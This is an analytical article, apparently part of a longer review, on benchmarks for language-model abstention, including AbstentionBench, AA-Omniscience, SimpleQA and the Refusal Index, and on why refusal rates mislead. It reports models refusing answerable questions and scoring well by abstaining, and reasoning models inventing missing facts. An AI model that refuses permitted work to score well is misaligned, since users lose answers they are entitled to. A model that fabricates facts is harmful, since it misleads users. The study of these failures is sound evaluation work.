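The size of the penalty made almost no difference, but this doesn't show that the models ignore penalties. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 raises the break-even chance of being correct from one in nine to one in three, so it should only change decisions about options whose chance lies between those two. In all the runs with different penalties, the prompt also told the model to abstain if no choice was correct, which applies whatever the penalty is. The penalty would have been more likely to matter in the prompt that gave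 only the scoring rule, but the researchers didn't vary it there.

The instruction mattered much more. Mentioning that all the choices might be wrong cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's wrong picks by more than two thirds. This may have helped the model notice the missing answer, or it may just have made the model more cautious. The study can't separate these effects, because the models never saw the original questions with the option to abstain. A model that always abstained would have scored perfectly after the deletion and lost no accuracy, since the researchers measured accuracy with a prompt that didn't allow abstaining. Caution alone can't explain the drop, because the models abstained more often on questions they had solved than on those they hadn't, but measuring its effect would require running the same prompt on the intact questions.

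Reasoning before answering also helped, because a model that hasn't worked out the answer can't easily detect that it is missing from the options. When the prompt asked for an answer without an explanation, the rate of wrong picks on solved questions rose from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate barely changed for GPT-5-mini, which reasons internally before replying.

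### Two wrong options and no refusal option

An earlier test did not list refusal as an option. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, asked questions such as "What is 0+0?" with two wrong options, 1 and 4, and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B." A model scored if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the right answer anyway. One version of the prompt warned that the answer might not be among the options, another gave no warning, and a third told the model to pick an option even if both were wrong.

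GPT-4o answered all the additions correctly when the right answer was one of the options. When both options were wrong, it scored 0% without the warning and 0.9% with it. Adding the warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.1% to 99%. Claude's knowledge of addition was the same both times, so its low score without the warning reflects how it treated the instruction to reply only with A or B.

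The scores are hard to interpret as a measure of judgment because a model could score only by disobeying an explicit instruction, and it is debatable whether it should. Some models were extremely obedient, though. When Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B always refused.

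The researchers conclude that training models to be helpful can weaken this ability. Without the warning, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 99% on the additions, and the version trained on human preferences scored 16%. But a base model is worse at following instructions, and it earns credit if it ignores the options and writes the sum. The pattern also varies between models. DeepSeekMath-7B scored 92% as a base model, 12% after instruction tuning and 100% after further training on human preferences.

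Scores here also depended on the wording of the instruction. Llama 3.1 405B scored 42.5% with the original instruction but averaged about 80% over six variants. Fifty human volunteers spotted an average of 2.02 out of three such trick questions, and 14 of them spotted none. These figures imply that at least 29 people spotted all three, which conflicts with the paper's statement that over 80% of participants struggled.

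### Scoring questions in pairs

*MoHoBench*, by Zhu, Duan and colleagues, also consists only of unanswerable questions, 12,158 in total, all about images. Its main measure of honesty is the refusal rate, which averaged 21.3% over 28 models. Llama 3.2 90B had the highest rate, at 55.3%, but this could reflect either an ability to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones or general caution. The average is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer.

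Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, take questions from an existing multiple-choice test about images and make them unsolvable in three ways. They delete the right option from 820 questions, replace all the options in 919 with those of an unrelated question, and swap the image in 356 for one unrelated to the question. They pair each unsolvable question with its solvable version, and a model scores on a pair only if it answers the solvable version correctly and declines the unsolvable one. They call the share of pairs on which a model scores its dual accuracy.

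Blind refusal does badly under this rule. Suppose a model knows every answer but refuses a random share $r$ of all questions. It gets the solvable version right with probability $1 - r$ and the unsolvable one with probability $r$, so it succeeds on a share

$$r(1 - r)$$

of the pairs. This is never more than 25%, and it is zero for a model that refuses everything. The average of the two accuracies would be 50% whatever the value of $r$, so it can't distinguish such a model from one that always answers.

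The researchers made the test even stricter by rotating the order of the options and requiring the model to succeed in every order. The next table shows dual accuracy, in percent, for the questions with a deleted option. The first column shows ordinary accuracy on the solvable versions, with a prompt designed to maximize it.

| | Solvable versions only | Pairs, no refusal option | Pairs, "None of the above" listed | Pairs, told to pick it if all options are wrong |
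|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5 | 0.5 | 39.3 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 53.2 | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4V | 80.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 56.1 |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but the table shows why paired scoring is useful. With the instruction in the last column, CogVLM would have looked excellent if tested only on the unsolvable questions, but it also chose "None of the above" for most of the solvable ones. Most models lost some accuracy on the solvable versions with this instruction, as GPT-4V and InfMLLM did when Wang and colleagues told them to decline when unsure.

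LLaVA-NeXT-34B did worse when the prompt listed a refusal option. Miyai and colleagues suggest that its training contained no questions where "None of the above" was the right choice. The drop could instead come from another instruction in those prompts, which told the model to answer directly with a letter. In preliminary tests, the researchers had found that a similar prompt made models much less likely to decline unsolvable questions.

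### Missing information and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* tests refusals in free text, without listed options. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets, totalling more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some are about events after the model's training, and some leave out necessary details. For example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

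The best-known result is about reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were made from, so each pair differed mainly in the reasoning training. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. They also did worse on mathematics and science questions, the subjects developers had trained them for. Some of these questions came from standard tests with everything before the final question removed, and the models often made up the missing facts.

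Giving s1.1, one of the models, more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions but didn't make it abstain more, and on one dataset it abstained less. Its chains of thought often contained doubt that didn't appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't abstain accordingly. Neither finding proves that the models would have refused if their answers had followed these doubts, because a chain of thought can also contain doubts about answerable questions. When the judge took the chains of thought into account, it counted more answerable questions as refused.

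The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. They found some support for this in Tülu 3, an open series of models released after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded checkable answers made the models abstain less often.

Kim and Jung's models, by contrast, refused more when they reasoned first, but the two tests pose different problems. When the right option is missing, a model can work out the answer and compare it with the list. When a necessary fact is missing, there is no answer to work out, and a model that expects every problem to have a solution may invent the fact. The two reasoning models were also early ones, built on models from 2024, and results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed, so the 24% figure shouldn't be applied to current models without new tests.

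### Recognizing a question by its form

The main objection to tests with unanswerable questions is that a model can often recognize such questions from the way they are written. It may have learned from examples to refuse familiar kinds of question, such as whether we are alone in the universe or what a photographed room smells of. It could then refuse them without checking what it knows. This habit wouldn't help with an obscure landmark, because a question about an obscure landmark reads just like one about a famous one.

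Several results support this objection. In *AbstentionBench*, models scored close to perfect on a set of questions with no known answers, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out details about the patient. In MM-SAP, GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Max refused a far larger share of the unanswerable questions than of the knowledge questions they should have refused.

Miyai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-34B on ordinary questions mixed with one type of unsolvable question, then tested it on all three types. The table shows the percentage of unsolvable questions that the model declined.

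| Type of unsolvable question in training | Right option deleted | Unrelated options | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option deleted | 73.9 | 96.4 | 63.8 |
| Unrelated options | 46.7 | 96.1 | 32.0 |
| Unrelated image | 55.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 |

A model that had learned to spot unrelated options almost perfectly still answered about two thirds of the questions paired with an unrelated image. Its dual accuracy on those questions was 26.7%, half of what it was without this training. Learning to decline one type of unsolvable question transferred poorly to another in this case, so there is little reason to expect it to transfer to questions about facts the model doesn't know.

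Pairing the questions addresses part of the objection. Both questions in a pair have the same wording, so a model that relied on wording alone would treat them alike and get one wrong. The list of options still looks ordinary after one is deleted, so the model has to compare the options with the question. GPT-4V's 56.1% therefore can't come from recognizing a type of question.

But pairs of this kind still don't test whether a model recognizes its own ignorance, since a model can lack a fact when nothing is wrong with the question. Each unsolvable version has a flaw in the question, the options or the image, and a model that knows more is better placed to find it.

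A tester could build pairs for that case too, by matching questions of the same form, such as two about landmarks. The tester would pick one that the model repeatedly gets right when it can't refuse, and one that it repeatedly gets wrong. The model would score only if it named the first landmark and refused to name the second. The pairs would differ from model to model, and the tester would have to choose them using forced answers before offering the refusal option.

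## What refusal rates hide

Many published results give only rates, without paired questions or a second pass. A hypothetical test of 1,000 answerable questions shows what these rates can miss. Three models take the test, and each would get 600 right if it had to answer every question.

Model A refuses 300 questions at random. Model B also refuses 300, but it would have got 240 of those wrong. Model D refuses 600 at random.

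| | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 420 | 540 | 240 |
| Answered wrongly | 280 | 160 | 160 |
| Refused, would have been right | 180 | 60 | 360 |
| Refused, would have been wrong | 120 | 240 | 240 |

Model B did best. It gave more right answers and fewer wrong answers than Model A, and 300 more right answers than Model D with the same number of wrong answers.

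### The rates and their denominators

| | Numerator | Denominator | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refusals | All questions | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers | Questions answered | 60% | 77% | 60% |
| Wrongful refusals | Refusals of questions the model would get right | All questions it would get right | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | All questions not answered correctly | 48% | 35% | 21% |
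| F-score | Twice the right answers | Twice the questions answered, plus refusals | 49% | 64% | 34% |
| Refusal rate on unanswerable questions | Refusals of unanswerable questions | All unanswerable questions | – | – | – |

The last row is empty because the test has no unanswerable questions.

A and B have the same refusal rate, although A's refusals are unrelated to its errors. Pan and colleagues object to the refusal rate for this reason.

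Accuracy on answered questions differs between A and B but is the same for A and D, even though D gave 180 fewer right answers. The denominator excludes refusals, so the rate doesn't show how many questions the model left unanswered. A model that answered only the ten questions it was surest of, and got them all right, would score 100%.

The rate of wrongful refusals measures how much knowledge a model withholds, but calculating it requires a second pass. Without one, testers often count every refusal of an answerable question as wrongful and divide by the number of answerable questions. In this example, that gives 30%, 30% and 60%, which are the refusal rates.

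### GPT-4V's low answer rate

In MM-SAP, GPT-4V refused a larger share of the questions than any other model. Wang and colleagues interpret GPT-4V's refusal rate alone as "indicating its superior ability to recognize what it does not know."

The answer rate doesn't depend on which questions a model refuses. GPT-4V answered 84% of the knowledge questions, and would have had the same rate if it had refused 16% of them at random. GPT-4V also had the lowest answer rate on the basic questions, but Wang and colleagues interpreted those refusals as excessive caution because they assumed that every model knows the answers.

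Accuracy on answered questions also isn't enough to show whether a model knows what it knows. On the knowledge questions, it was 76% for GPT-4V and 80% for Qwen-VL-Max, which answered 97% of them. Qwen-VL-Max may have scored higher because it recognized more of the landmarks and brands. The evidence that GPT-4V can tell what it knows comes from the second pass, where it correctly answered only about a quarter of the questions it had refused.

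Refusal rates are more informative when compared between sets of questions. GPT-4V refused about 6% of the basic questions, 16% of the knowledge questions and 77% of the unanswerable ones. A model that refused at random would have had about the same rate on all three, so GPT-4V distinguished between the sets. But these rates don't show whether the knowledge questions it refused were the ones it couldn't answer.

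### The hallucination rate

Model D has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, 21%, compared with 35% for B. Each refusal adds to the denominator, even if the model would have answered correctly. D refused 360 questions that it would have answered correctly, which makes its 160 errors look rarer. If the denominator were the 400 questions that each model would get wrong if forced to answer, the rate would be 40% for both B and D, and 70% for A.

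Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, publishes the hallucination rate for its test AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer in their own words, so blind guessing rarely works. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because refusing is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model sorts the replies into $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted. The two main measures are

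$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}.$$

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate measures how often a model answers incorrectly "when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing the answer". This would be accurate if models refused only when they didn't know the answer, but a model like D also refuses many questions it should have answered, and the denominator includes them.

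A hallucination rate can also be mistaken for the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) warns against this. The article reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, got 57% of the questions right, the highest accuracy at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

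The same calculation works for other models. In the next table, the first and fourth columns of figures are published percentages, and the others are calculated from them.

| | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8 | 20 | 72 | 22 | −12 |

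MiniCPM5-2B, a small open model, is a real example of a model like Model D, though it knows far less. It has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but more than 70% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 39% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that the model attempted only 29% of the questions and that its index score came from abstaining rather than from accuracy.

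Jackson and colleagues describe Claude 4.5 Haiku as having lower knowledge and higher reliability, and they point out that it is more reliable than models of similar accuracy. The hallucination rate works well for that comparison because, if two models get the same number of questions right, the one with the lower rate has given fewer wrong answers. But Grok 4 was right on about half of the questions it answered, and Claude 4.5 Haiku on about 42%, so a user who received an answer from each would have more reason to trust Grok 4's.

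In early September 2026, a page from Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given the model an index of −1 and described its refusals as an "honest posture". If both figures describe the same version, the model got at most about 1% of the questions right.

The index is less misleading, because a refusal neither adds nor subtracts points. In the invented test, it would be 14 for Model A, 38 for B and 8 for D, and a model that answered everything would get 20. But a model that refused every question would get 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth among their 36 models. They considered the problem rare in practice, since none of their models attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. MiniCPM5-2B attempts far fewer, and MiniCPM5-1B refuses almost every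 question.

Accuracy and the hallucination rate also count toward the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a more prominent score that combines nine evaluations. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, version 5.0 of the index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. With these weights, the two measures would add the following points to each invented model's total out of 100.

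| | From accuracy | From non-hallucination | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Model A | 4.2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Model B | 5.4 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Model D | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Refuses everything | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Models A and D refuse at random, yet both score higher than a model that answers everything. A developer could therefore gain a fraction of a point by making a model refuse more questions, even at random. A model with a forced accuracy below 50% would score higher by refusing everything than by answering everything.

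### SimpleQA's F-score

The F-score in the first table of rates comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions and the source of the Rosenblatt Award question. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wanted a single number that would reward a model for answering many questions and for being right when it answers. They took the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on answered questions. If $c$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $r$ the share refused, this is

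$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1 - r}{c}} = \frac{2c}{2 - r}.$$

Later benchmarks have adopted this scoring, including the one in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025).

A model that answers everything has an F-score equal to its accuracy, which is 60% in the invented test. Model B's F-score is above 60% and those of Models A and D are below it, so the F-score ranks the three models sensibly. But it penalizes wrong answers very little when scores are low, as these SimpleQA results show. The figures are in percent, and the hallucination rates were calculated from the published shares.

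| | Right | Wrong | Refused | F-score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | 98 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini has a slightly higher F-score than Claude 3 Haiku, although it gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Claude 3 Haiku has a much lower hallucination rate, but about 79% of the answers it gave were wrong. Neither measure shows whether Claude 3 Haiku could have answered any of the questions it refused, because SimpleQA has no second pass.

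Wei and colleagues note that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. The threshold is actually lower. Suppose that a model has a chance $p$ of getting one more question right. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by the number of questions shows what happens to the score. Answering adds 2 to the denominator and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator. Refusing adds 1 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. On a large test, answering gives the higher expected score when

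$$p > \frac{F}{2},$$

where $F$ is the model's score on the other questions. GPT-4o should therefore answer whenever it is more than about 19% sure, and Claude 3 Haiku whenever it is more than about 4% sure. The worse a model does on the test, the more it gains from guessing.

Grading also affects these rates. SimpleQA counts a reply as not attempted if it leaves out part of the correct answer and contradicts none of it. If the answer is 120,000, "around 100k" counts as not attempted, even though the model tried to answer. AA-Omniscience has a separate category for partly correct answers but includes them in the denominator of the hallucination rate. A 10% refusal rate can therefore mean different things on the two tests.

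### The mix of questions

Like MM-SAP's total, these rates depend on which questions the tester includes. Suppose the tester adds 1,000 unanswerable questions to the invented test. Model B refuses 800 of them. Models A and D can't distinguish these questions from the others, so A refuses 300 and D refuses 600.

| | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, before | 30% | 30% | 60% |
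| Refusal rate, after | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| Accuracy on answered questions, before | 60% | 77% | 60% |
| Accuracy on answered questions, after | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate, before | 48% | 35% | 21% |
| Hallucination rate, after | 62% | 25% | 32% |

Model B handles the original questions exactly as before, but its accuracy on answered questions falls by 17 points. Its hallucination rate also falls, by 10 points, and is now lower than Model D's.

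The hallucination rate (wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals) also depends on how difficult the test is. A model that refuses 30% of all questions at random has a hallucination rate of 48% if its forced accuracy is 60%. Although the model refuses in the same way each time, the rate falls to 19% on an easy test where its forced accuracy is 90% and rises to 65% on a hard test where its forced accuracy is 20%.

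When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy to be useful. Most models' index scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions rather than any decline in the models. The figures for GPT-5.5 and MiniCPM5-2B come from the earlier version and aren't comparable with version 1.1 scores.

### Too few refusals

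A rate can rest on so few refusals that chance could explain it, as with InfMLLM's 25 refusals in MM-SAP. Suppose Model B had refused only five questions and would have got four of them wrong, the same 80% as before. A model with the same knowledge that refused five questions at random would pick at least four it would have got wrong about 9% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for 240 out of 300.

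A large test doesn't guarantee enough refusals. GPT-4o refused 1.0% of SimpleQA, which is only about 43 questions.

### Reporting only one side

Some papers report refusals only on the questions that a model should refuse. Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information was missing. On SelfAware, they report that it refused 91.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 82.3% for the model they started from. They give no figures for SelfAware's answerable questions, so a model that refused every question would score 100% on the measure they report.

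A high refusal rate on SelfAware is not enough to show that a model can recognize unanswerable questions. The starting model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, had a rate of 82.3%, higher than the 72.1% for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. But on Abstain-Test, which Liang and colleagues built themselves, the Qwen model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones (18.8% compared with 9.4%).

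For Abstain-Test, the paper reports refusal rates for both unanswerable and answerable questions, which makes the improvement much easier to assess. Training raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%, but refusals of answerable questions only from 18.8% to 20.4%. If the model had only become more cautious, both rates would have risen substantially. The improvement on SelfAware may be equally genuine, but we can't tell from the published figure.

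Liang and colleagues also trained versions with different penalties for refusing an answerable question. The table shows Abstain-Test results for two of these versions and for a version trained without any unanswerable questions. The last column was calculated from the others.

| | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions right | Right among answerable questions answered |
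|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 72% |
| Full penalty (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 72% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 68% |

The first column alone would make the version with no penalty look best. But that version refused many more answerable questions than Abstain-R1 and was no more accurate on those it answered, so the extra refusals were no better than random ones.

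The bottom row also qualifies the paper's claim that the gains don't come with worse performance on answerable questions. The claim holds against the starting model, which got 48.8% of them right. But a model given the same kind of training without unanswerable questions got 67.5% right, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1's refusal rate on answerable questions was about 20 points higher, so if it did as well as the other model on the rest, roughly half of the extra refusals replaced right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions and how much harm an invented answer does.

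### What rates are good for

A tester can calculate the rates of correct answers and refusals by running the test only once, without repeated sampling, and sorting the replies into right, wrong and refused.

Users also have good reason to care about the refusal rate itself. Model D will frustrate anyone who relies on it for answers, whatever the reason for its refusals. The rate can also indicate how many searches a system would make. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems that can look things up. If such a system searched the web after every refusal, Model D would trigger 600 searches per 1,000 questions, twice as many as Model B. But no one could tell from the refusal rate that 360 of D's searches were unnecessary.

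Several rates together can sometimes provide evidence of discrimination even without a second pass. As of November 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience with an index of 54, and its hallucination rate was 11%. These two figures imply it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so about 93% of its clearly right or wrong answers were right. If it had refused at random, it could have got about 93% of the whole test right. No model got more than 68% right, so Gemini 4 Carbon probably refused many questions that it would have got wrong.

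Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% correctly, had an index of 46, which means it got about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A user who checks every answer might still prefer Claude Fable 5.1, because it gave more right answers.

### The counts to publish

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the counts behind the rates, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. The counts for Model B on the extended test would look like this:

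| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered correctly | 540 | Not possible |
| Answered wrongly | 160 | 200 |
| Refused | 300 | 800 |
| Partly correct or unusable replies | 0 | 0 |
| Refused, right on second pass | 60 | Not possible |
| Refused, wrong on second pass | 240 | Not needed |

Readers can use these counts to calculate every rate in this section, recalculate the rates for a different mix of questions, and see whether a model refused too few questions to support a conclusion. A tester who can't run a second pass should report at least the first five rows, which are enough to calculate every rate except wrongful refusals. In a multiple-choice test, the tester should also state the number of options so that readers can correct the second-pass results for guessing.

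Published counts also make mistakes easier to find. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy was 38.2% on all questions and 38.0% on the questions it answered. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because leaving out refusals only shrinks the denominator. The paper also lists the shares of wrong answers and refusals, so a reader can calculate that the second figure should be 38.6%.

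## Do refusals fall on the questions a model would get wrong?

A tester can use the counts from two passes to calculate a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on how often the model refuses. Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index for this purpose. Psychologists have long used related measures to study how well people's confidence tracks their errors, and several papers from 2026 apply these measures to language models.

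### The Refusal Index

For any question, a model has some chance of refusing it and some chance of getting it wrong if it has to answer. The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between these two chances across questions. It is 1 if both chances rank the questions in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A model that starts refusing more often keeps its score as long as both orders stay the same.

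A tester can't see these chances, only whether the model refused and whether its answer was right. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the index from two passes. If the model still refuses on the second pass, they count its reply as wrong. Here are the resulting counts for the invented Model B, which refused 300 of 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 540 | 160 | 700 |
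| Refused, then forced | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The next step is to imagine that each question has two hidden scores. The score $Z_R$ measures how strongly the question inclines the model to refuse, and $Z_W$ measures how hard the question is for the model. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The model refuses when $Z_R$ is above a cut-off $\tau_R$, and its forced answer is wrong when $Z_W$ is above a cut-off $\tau_W$.

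The totals determine the cut-offs. If $r$ is the refusal rate, $\mu$ is the share of wrong answers when the refused questions are forced, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has this share below it, then

$$\tau_R = \Phi^{-1}(1 - r), \qquad \tau_W = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu).$$

For Model B, these are 0.52 and 0.25. The only unknown left is $\rho$, which determines how often both scores are above their cut-offs:

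$$p_{11}(\rho) = P(Z_R > \tau_R,\ Z_W > \tau_W).$$

This is the expected share of questions that the model refuses and would get wrong. Subtracting it from the totals gives the other three shares:

$$p_{10} = r - p_{11}, \qquad p_{01} = \mu - p_{11}, \qquad p_{00} = 1 - r - \mu + p_{11}.$$

The first index is 1 for a refusal and the second is 1 for a wrong answer. A computer then looks for the $\rho$ that makes the observed counts $n_{ab}$ most likely, by maximizing

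$$\ell(\rho) = \sum_{a,b} n_{ab} \log p_{ab}(\rho).$$

Because the totals are fixed, choosing one cell determines the other three, so the best $\rho$ is simply the one that reproduces the counts. If Model B's refusals were unrelated to its errors, 30% × 40% = 12% of the questions would be both refused and wrong. The actual share is 24%, which requires a $\rho$ of about 0.77. A standard formula converts this into a rank correlation:

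$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right) \approx 0.75.$$

Model D also refused 240 questions that it would have got wrong, but it refused 600 in all, which is 60% of the test. It would have got 40% of the test wrong, so random refusals would be expected to include 60% × 40% = 24% of the test, or the same number of wrong answers. Its index is therefore 0. Model A's index is also 0, because it refused 120 questions that it would have got wrong, which is the 12% expected by chance.

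The same calculation on the second-pass counts from MM-SAP gives about 0.64 for GPT-4V and 0.09 for InfMLLM-7b. GPT-4V's refusals were therefore much more concentrated on questions it would get wrong, consistent with the odds ratios of 9 for GPT-4V and 1.3 for InfMLLM-7b.

The first input to the short program that Pan and colleagues publish should be correct answers as a share of all questions, although their text describes it as accuracy on answered questions. For Model B, the right input is 54%. Entering 77% instead would produce an index of almost 1.

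### Refusing more with the same index

The fitted model also predicts what would happen if a model became more or less cautious without changing its discrimination. The share of questions it answers correctly at a refusal rate $r$ is

$$P(Z_R \le \tau_R,\ Z_W \le \tau_W).$$

This share equals the forced accuracy when the model refuses no questions, and falls to zero when the model refuses all of them. Between these points, a higher index means the model loses fewer correct answers. The next table shows the results the formula predicts for Model B if it refused as often as Model D.

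| | Model B, refusing 30% | Model B, refusing 60% (predicted) | Model D, refusing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 540 | 362 | 240 |
| Wrong | 160 | 38 | 160 |
| F-score | 64% | 52% | 34% |
| Refusal Index | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Model B's F-score drops by 12 points when it refuses more questions, even though it is just as good at picking which ones to refuse.

### How the index performed

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on five datasets, most of them with free-form answers. They wrote four first-pass prompts to vary how cautious the models were on SimpleQA. The mildest told the model to answer only if confident, and all ten of its worked examples gave an answer. The strictest told the model to prefer refusing to "risking a wrong answer", and six of its ten examples were refusals.

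The paper reports how much each measure varied across the prompts for five of the models. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.19 for accuracy on answered questions, 0.22 for the F-score and 0.39 for the refusal rate. For the Refusal Index, the coefficient was 0.09 or less in four of the five models and 0.23 in the fifth, Gemma 3 12B. The main result for Gemma 3 12B also contains an error, because the published index of 0.25 lies outside its confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

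The researchers also compared the index with a measure that takes much more computation. They asked each question 100 times, counted how often the model refused, and calculated how well this frequency separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong. Across models, the index had a correlation of 0.85 with this measure, higher than that of any other statistic they tried.

Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index between models in the paper's main comparison, and almost none in the table of individual SimpleQA results. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 shared the highest index on SimpleQA, 0.52, although Haiku answered only 7% of the questions and got 2% of the full set right. GPT-4.1 got 34% right but had an index of 0.28. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest index, 0.12. Pan and colleagues found that a model's developer predicted its index better than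 its size did.

The index was lower when the information supplied with the question didn't settle the answer. Five models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The average fell to 0.32 when the researchers mixed in an equal number of questions whose accompanying passages lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when the passages contradicted each other instead. A model can be fairly good at detecting that it can't recall a fact but worse at detecting that a passage doesn't supply one.

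### Weaknesses of the index

The Refusal Index ranks models less consistently than the F-score does. Pan and colleagues ranked models in eight settings and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning they were identical. W was 0.90 for the F-score and 0.47 for the Refusal Index. Much of the F-score's consistency comes from accuracy, since ranking by accuracy alone gave a W of 0.87.

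The researchers therefore removed the part of each measure that accuracy and the refusal rate could explain. The index kept a W of 0.49 and the F-score fell to 0.39, which they take as evidence that the index captures something more stable. But this result depends on removing both effects. When they removed only the effect of accuracy, accuracy on answered questions was more consistent than the index (0.63 compared with 0.50). When they removed only the effect of the refusal rate, the F-score was more consistent than the index (0.48 compared with 0.35).

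Pan and colleagues assume hidden bell curves, and their main check can't test that assumption. With the totals fixed, only one cell of the table is free, so normal curves and the three alternative shapes they tried can all reproduce any table in which refusals and errors tend to occur together. The better fit they report for normal curves must come from something else, such as a fitting routine that missed the best value. The four prompts provide a better test, because a single $\rho$ has to account for four sets of counts.

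That test assumes that a stricter prompt changes only how cautious a model is. If a prompt also made a model better or worse at choosing what to refuse, a good measure should change. Gemma's unstable index could therefore reflect either a flaw in the statistic or a real change in how well Gemma chooses what to refuse.

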